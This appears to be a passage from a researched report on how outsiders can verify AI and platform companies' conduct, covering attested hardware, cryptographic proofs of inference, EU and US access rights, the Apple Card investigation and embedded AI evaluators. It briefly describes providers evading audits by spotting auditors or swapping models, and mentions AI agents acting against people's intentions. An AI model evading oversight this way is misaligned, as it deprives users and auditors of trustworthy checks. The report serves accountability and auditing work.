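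Running a model this way now slows it only slightly. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found that Nvidia's H100 chips processed 4% to 8% less text. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a slowdown of about 1% to 3% on the newer B200 when they configured the software well, and 30% to 40% when they did not. Asad and Grunseid work for the firm Confidential.ai, and their study measured speed, not security.

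In *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), the hardware also protects the audit. The auditor loads the test and the company loads its encrypted model, so neither has to show its material to the other. The hardware runs the test and signs a result that includes the model's fingerprint. Users can later check that the same model is answering them. The prototype ran on ordinary processors and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on an unprotected graphics chip. Attested graphics chips should remove most of that difference.

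Attestation can't settle every part of an accusation. The fingerprint covers the software loaded at the start, so it might miss a reasoning setting that the company sends with each request. It also can't show that the approved software is fair. Customers have to trust the chip's manufacturer and, to some extent, whoever holds the machine, who may be the accused company. SecurityWeek reports that researchers with physical access to a server defeated this protection, and Intel (2025) considers such attacks outside the scope of its safeguards.

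Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, estimates that attested AI services are two to three years from general use. The technology exists, but Ansari found that Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did not offer it through their model APIs. The main remaining obstacle is the companies' decision not to build it into those products.

### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust the hardware. The company first publishes a commitment, which fixes the model's weights without revealing them. For each answer, it writes the model's calculation as a large set of equations and produces a short proof that it knows numbers satisfying all of them. The customer can check the proof without repeating the calculation, and a false proof has almost no chance of passing.

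Checking a proof usually takes seconds or less, but producing one is slow. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, cite about 13 minutes for a 13-billion-parameter model to process 2,048 tokens once with a proof. The start-up Attestable has since reported proving 53 tokens per second for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 on a single H100, according to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*. That is roughly 20 times as fast per token, on a larger model but with a newer chip. Attestable had not named its proof system by mid-August, so outsiders could not assess how hard it would be to cheat. Ansari estimates that proofs for leading models are five to ten years away, which may be too pessimistic.

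Companies can also choose to prove only part of the work. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, divided a calculation by the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 into 163 chunks. Their software committed to the values at every boundary between chunks before it received the selection of chunks to prove. It then proved the first and last chunks and three of the other 161, which took 21 minutes. If one of those 161 was false, the audit had a 1.9% chance of including it. It would take about 160 independent audits to have a 95% chance of catching the same kind of cheating at least once.

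*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes an even faster method, which checks selected paths through the calculation. This method committed to the whole record in 5.8 milliseconds, while an earlier system took 388 seconds to produce a full proof for a 7-billion-parameter model.

Guo and colleagues sample whole requests instead. Their auditor poses as an ordinary customer and asks for proofs only after receiving the answers. If the company cheats on 10% of requests and each check catches only 1% of the false answers, one request in 1,000 would expose it, and about 3,000 requests would give a 95% chance of catching it. The prototype slowed the service by about 1%. The method fails if the company can recognise the auditor. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) proposes that the company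 commit to a record of the model's internal activity before the auditor asks to see any of it, to prevent the company from preparing a special answer for auditors. This added at most 2.1% to the running time when the service handled 32 requests together.

All these methods check a calculation against a specified model. Lim and Yong write that a commitment binds "particular weights, not a marketing name", so someone still has to establish that those weights belong to the advertised product. The version of the model in their proof used whole-number arithmetic and chose the same next token as the ordinary model only about 85% of the time. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) shows how a company could prove its model's score on a bias test without revealing the weights. Such a proof makes the score trustworthy but can't show that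 the test measured the right thing.

### Companies' objections

Companies have a good reason to protect their users' data. Removing names is not always enough. Uber traced Consumer Reports' volunteers without their names, and someone else with suitable records might do the same with published trip logs. But many disputes do not need the most sensitive material. In the invented case, investigators needed the time, account type and effort setting of each request, but not the conversations. Removing detail does make the data less informative, as Chicago's rounded fares show.

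Trade secrets are a weaker reason to refuse narrow requests than broad ones. Uber could let an auditor confirm whether battery level enters the fare calculation without publishing the calculation. Broad access is riskier because, as Cen and Alur note, it brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system. Casper and colleagues suggest holding AI auditors to the confidentiality rules that financial auditors follow. They add that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers.

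Some rules stop working once everyone knows them. If X published the posting rate that triggers a spam restriction, spammers would stay just below it. Players who knew exactly how a game measured skill could lose on purpose to get easier opponents. A company can show such rules to auditors in confidence and tell users when it restricts them, without revealing the threshold. Even that notice might prompt a spammer to open a new account. But this is no reason to withhold information that users can't exploit, such as the odds in MapleStory, since knowing them did not help anyone get a better result from a Cube.

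Access can also create security risks, especially if an auditor could copy a valuable model. Having auditors work on the company's own systems reduces this risk, but it can be hard to decide what is safe to share. Casper and colleagues explain that sharing a small subset of a model's weights may be harmless, while sharing some calculations based on the weights could let an outsider reconstruct them. They suggest a process for settling objections to specific requests, in which a company would have to explain why a particular kind of access is dangerous instead of refusing every request.

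## What rights do outsiders have to that access today?

An outsider's rights to a company's records depend on who they are and where they live. As of late 2026, European law grants the broadest rights, at least on paper. Academics can apply for the largest platforms' internal data, and anyone can ask a company for the data it holds about them. Americans rely more on regulators, lawsuits and their own tests.

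### Applying for platform data in the EU

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, places extra duties on services that reach about 45 million people in the EU each month, or 10% of the population. The European Commission decides which services qualify and enforces those duties. It has long listed Facebook, TikTok and X, and it added ChatGPT, Roblox and Reddit in August 2026, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026). Uber and Claude are not on the list. The duties start four months after the Commission notifies a company, so they apply to the three new services from around the end of 2026.

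Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers two routes to data. They can ask a platform directly for public data, such as posts and view counts. Since 29 October 2025, they have also been able to apply through a regulator for non-public data. *Finally, Access* (Ohme and Seiling, 2026) gives exposure logs and moderation records as examples. An exposure log records which posts a platform displayed to whom, so it could establish whether an account had lost reach. Moderation records could show whether the platform had restricted the account.

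An application for non-public data goes through these steps:

1. The researcher checks that public data would not be enough and registers on an EU portal.
2. She applies to the regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base, or to her own country's regulator, which passes on a first assessment. Most of the large platforms are based in Ireland, so the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, makes most of the final decisions.
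3. She proves that she meets seven conditions, which Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* summarises. She must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose her funding, keep the data secure, need everything she asks for, study a systemic risk in the EU and publish her results free of charge.
4. If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a "reasoned request", which requires the platform to provide the data.
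5. The platform can ask the regulator to amend the request, for example to protect trade secrets, and the dispute may go to mediation.
6. The two sides sign any necessary agreements and the researcher gets access, which the regulator can later withdraw. The law firm Matheson describes these last stages on Mondaq.

Newspapers, trade unions and ordinary users can't take this route. Researchers can, but only to study systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections or fundamental rights. The act includes consumer protection among those rights, so a researcher could argue that secretly downgrading ChatGPT for millions of people is a systemic risk, but that argument is untested.

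The regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). None had been successful by mid-September, according to a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, reported in Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026).

Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi applied with a colleague on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. They asked for TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election, including posts that users had reported and TikTok's internal enforcement guidelines. The Irish regulator rejected their application on 19 February 2026 because it failed five of the seven conditions (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026, *If at first you don't succeed*). They had not proved that they worked at universities,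 because their documents were in a language that the regulator doesn't accept. The regulator also wanted better reasons for the data and periods they had chosen, and stronger evidence that they could keep the data secure.

The two researchers accept much of the blame. They applied before the regulators had published guidance. They now advise others to treat an application as a legal procedure and involve their university's lawyers from the start. Under the Law Reform Commission's revised *Broadcasting Act 2009*, applicants refused by the Irish regulator have 14 days to ask for a review.

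Some of these difficulties will probably pass as regulators and universities gain experience, but the procedure may remain slow. The first decision alone takes about 80 working days, or 16 weeks, and the platform can object only after that. The three changes that made Claude Code worse in 2026 all began and ended in less than seven weeks. The procedure is therefore much better suited to studying a lasting feature of a platform, such as how its feed treats political posts, than a temporary fault.

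### The fine on X

In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the Digital Services Act (DSA). Of this, €40 million was for obstructing researchers who wanted public data, according to *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026). The Commission found that X had interpreted the eligibility rules too narrowly, handled applications badly and limited how much data researchers could collect and for how long. X's terms also banned scraping (using software to collect data from web pages).

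In July 2026 the European Commission accepted X's plan to comply with the Digital Services Act. X promised to give eligible researchers free access, decide on their applications faster and stop forbidding them to scrape public data. It has until mid-January 2027 to make the changes, and must then submit an independent audit. According to the Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), the board of national regulators considered the plan insufficient, partly because of weaknesses in the audit. The Commission accepted it anyway after clarifying several points.

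Even researchers with access may not get the data they need. Bekavac and Palmieri used sock-puppet accounts to record what Instagram and TikTok showed people around the 2024 American and 2025 German elections, then requested the same posts through the platforms' official research tools. Instagram's tool left out 49% of the posts because the accounts behind them had too few followers. TikTok's tool supplied only 32 of the 186 pieces of information that its website sends to a user's browser. Much of the missing information concerned the platforms' own actions, such as the labels showing that they had moderated a post or ranked it lower, which someone investigating a shadowban would need.

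The researchers could measure these gaps only because they had collected their own data. X's promise on scraping may therefore be the most useful part of its plan, though X could still block scrapers by technical means.

### Requests for one's own data

Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, anyone can ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. The company normally has a month to respond and can't charge a fee. If software alone makes a decision that significantly affects someone, that person can also ask for meaningful information about the logic behind it.

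Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola tested these rights in the Netherlands, where both companies had European headquarters. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled largely in the drivers' favour in three cases. Uber had deactivated the accounts of several drivers it accused of fraud. It said its staff had reviewed the decisions, but the court considered the staff's role in most of them little more than symbolic. The court ordered Uber to explain how it used drivers' data to set pay and allocate work, and Ola to explain the scores it used to estimate how likely a driver was to commit fraud. The companies had objected that this would reveal trade secrets, but the court found that the drivers' interests outweighed the objection.

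These rulings bear directly on the suspicion that Uber offers drivers different pay for the same trip depending on their past behaviour. But drivers can win a court order and still not get an explanation. In October 2023 an Amsterdam court found that Uber had still not fully complied and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties. In January 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €10 million, partly for making it needlessly difficult for drivers to request their data.

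The EU's Court of Justice strengthened the right to an explanation in February 2025, in a case about a customer who was refused a phone contract after an automated credit check. The court ruled that the company must explain in understandable terms how it used the customer's data, and that handing over a complicated formula is not enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer can see.

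Social media users may have a similar right. The EDPB, the body that brings together the EU's data protection authorities, says it "cannot be excluded" that a feed's choice of content is a decision of this kind, particularly when the consequences are serious (EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026)). A performer who lost most of her income when her posts stopped spreading would have a better claim than someone who got fewer likes.

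One person's records seldom show how the company treated anyone else, so people may need to pool their records, as the drivers in the Oxford study did.

### Pricing laws and lawsuits in the United States

Since November 2025, New York has required most businesses that set personalised prices using customers' data to display the notice "this price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". The state's attorney general can seek up to $1,000 for each violation. A ride-hailing company doesn't have to display the notice if it uses a passenger's location only to calculate a fare from distance and time.

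The notice required by New York law doesn't identify the data the company used or show whether that data raised the price. Uber began displaying the notice while insisting that its prices depended only on geography and demand. If the same words appear beside every fare, a passenger learns nothing from them about her own fare. The law does create a risk for a company that hides its personalised pricing, because a former employee or an outside test could reveal that it omitted the notice.

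In 2026 Connecticut and Maryland went further and limited personalised pricing itself. For a customer who already knows she is being charged more, a limit is more useful than a notice. But the limits don't give customers a right to inspect the pricing software, so proving a violation still takes outside tests or a state investigation.

Americans can also get access to company records by suing. In discovery, the stage of a lawsuit before trial, each side can demand relevant documents and question witnesses under oath. This is one of the few ways a private person can get evidence of intent. However, a judge will usually dismiss a claim before discovery unless the plaintiff can point to facts that make it plausible. An outside test can supply those facts even if it is too weak to win the case.

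Many companies' terms of service also require customers to take disputes to private arbitration and bar them from suing as a group. An arbitrator may allow only limited discovery, and a customer who suspects an overcharge of $2 has little reason to proceed alone. If a lawsuit does reach discovery, the judge can order both sides to keep the documents secret, so other customers may not learn what the plaintiffs find.

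### The legal risks of testing

Outside testers often have to break a company's terms of service, which commonly forbid scraping and fake accounts. In 2016 four researchers, including Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove from the 2015 audit of Uber, sued the US government. They wanted to create fake profiles on recruitment websites to test whether the software discriminated by race or sex, but feared that breaking the sites' terms could lead to prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation.

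In March 2020 the judge in *Sandvig v. Barr* ruled that breaking a public website's terms of service is not in itself a crime under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Other courts did not have to follow him, but the Supreme Court also interpreted the law narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021. Prosecution for an ordinary audit is now unlikely.

A company can still close a researcher's account or sue for breach of contract. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertisements. Volunteers had agreed to donate their data by installing a browser extension that recorded the political advertisements they saw. Facebook said it was protecting privacy as its settlement with the FTC required. The FTC replied that the settlement did not stop Facebook from making exceptions for research in the public interest.

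A safe harbour is a promise or law that protects researchers who follow certain rules. The proposed Platform Accountability and Transparency Act would create one for people who responsibly collect public data from large platforms, but Congress has not passed it. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that AI companies promise not to sue good-faith testers or suspend their accounts. The second promise matters more for the tests of model substitution described earlier, because an auditor can't run them without an account.

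### The Apple Card investigation

A regulator with compulsory powers can obtain information that users and researchers can't. In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that Apple Card, a credit card from Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs, had given him a credit limit 20 times his wife's. They filed joint tax returns, and she had the better credit score. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak then said his own limit was ten times his wife's. According to Hansson, Apple's staff could not explain the gap, and one of them blamed the algorithm. His wife's limit was raised to match his soon after he complained.

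Goldman Sachs replied that it did not know applicants' sex when it made its decisions. Even if this was true, its software could still have discriminated through other information that differs between men and women. Outsiders had no good way to check, because couples with equal credit limits were unlikely to post about them.

New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises the Goldman Sachs bank that issued the Apple Card, opened an investigation within days of the first complaints. It reviewed thousands of pages of records, interviewed people who had complained and obtained the bank's data on nearly 400,000 applicants from New York. The data ran from the card's launch to the first complaints, so they could not reflect any improvement the bank made in its treatment of women in response to the publicity.

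The department used regression analysis, which estimates whether sex still makes a difference after allowing for factors such as income, debt and credit score. Its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) concluded that men and women with similar credit records generally got similar results. It found no unlawful discrimination, whether deliberate or as a side effect of the bank's rules.

With so many applicants, the analysis could detect very small differences. If half of the 400,000 were women and the bank approved 60% of applications, a simple comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.43 percentage points between men's and women's approval rates. In a volunteer test with 200 men and 200 women, the gap would have to be about 14 points to have the same chance of being detected.

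The bank was able to show which factors had determined the decision for each person who complained. It assessed each applicant separately, as the law allows, although many couples had assumed that sharing their finances would get them the same limit. One spouse might have a mortgage and several cards in his own name, while the other had mostly used his cards as an additional cardholder and so had a shorter record as a borrower. The users were right that their limits differed, but the department's evidence contradicted their explanation for the difference.

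The department still criticised the companies for poor customer service and a lack of transparency, which it said had undermined trust in the decisions. A clear explanation at the start might have prevented much of the dispute, which took 16 months to investigate.

The department's analysis compared women only with men who had similar incomes and credit records, so it couldn't reveal unfairness in those incomes and records. If women had shorter borrowing histories because banks once preferred to lend to their husbands, the resulting lower credit limits would still count as legitimate. The department acknowledged a wider problem of unequal access to credit and called for modernising the rules.

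The applicants' data remain private, so the public has to trust the department's analysis. It is easier to trust than a company's own analysis because the department chose the method and was not selling the card. The department also had legal authority over the bank, as South Korea's regulator had over Nexon in the MapleStory case.

In February 2026 Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, ordered Meta, TikTok and X to provide detailed figures on content moderation, including how many users had seen harmful content. The companies challenged the demands in the High Court and lost in October, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog* (2026). Ofcom can therefore get figures for the whole user base. But an expert taskforce concluded in September that British academics still face significant barriers to social media data (Gardener, *Taskforce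 publishes final report on improving access to social media data*, 2026).

### Evaluators inside AI companies

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving employee-like access to six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. They have company equipment, desks and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). No regulation required this access, which is close to the top of the ladder described in the previous section.

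METR publishes its own conclusions. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require METR to remove confidential information. METR can then tell readers that Anthropic has done so and whether the missing information mattered to its findings. METR did this in November in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR was free to give its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

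Readers of that assessment therefore know METR's conclusion and that much of the support is missing, but they can't fully check the reasoning. METR does publish disagreements. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the catastrophic risks from models in July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed one of Anthropic's early warning thresholds.

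OpenAI announced a similar arrangement with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November 2026. Each organisation works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026). A delay would matter little for a question about long-term risk, but it could make a finding about a temporary fault useless to the customers affected.

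Neither arrangement appears to cover consumer complaints. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the purpose as assessing the risks of building powerful models. METR's list of its work includes autonomous capabilities, risk assessments and AI incidents, meaning cases such as an AI agent acting against people's intentions. OpenAI has described earlier outside testing in similar terms, with subjects such as deception, biology and hacking.

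METR's evaluators at Anthropic may well be able to see the records that would settle a customer's complaint, such as Claude's daily totals of reasoning tokens for February 2026. But customers have no right to ask METR to look at those records, and METR has no duty to respond.
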